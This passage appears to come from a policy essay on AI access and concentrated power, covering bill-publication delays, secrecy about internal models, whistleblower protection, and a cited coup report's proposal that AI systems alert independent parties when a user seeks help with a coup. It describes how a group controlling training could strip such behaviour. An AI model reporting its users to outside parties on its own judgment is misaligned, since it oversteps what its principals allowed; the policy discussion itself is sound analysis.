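No access policy looks adequate for the conditions in the last five rows. Some have partial remedies outside access policy. For example, a legislature could require two weeks between publishing a bill and voting on it, which would give a newspaper time to find the audit exemption. Such a delay would not help in an election, where the date is fixed and people start voting before it.

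Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a law requiring companies to disclose their internal models works only if they comply or someone reports them. The coup report recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation for whistleblowers. It also proposes that AI systems alert independent parties if a user asks for help with a coup. But a leader who controlled the system's training could remove that behaviour, and one who had replaced his staff with AI would have fewer people who might report him.

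When one group controls the government, the courts and the suppliers, it can withdraw everyone else's access. Copies of open-weight models might survive on private computers, and people could use them to work out what the group was doing. They would still need a newspaper that could print their findings or a court that would hear the case.
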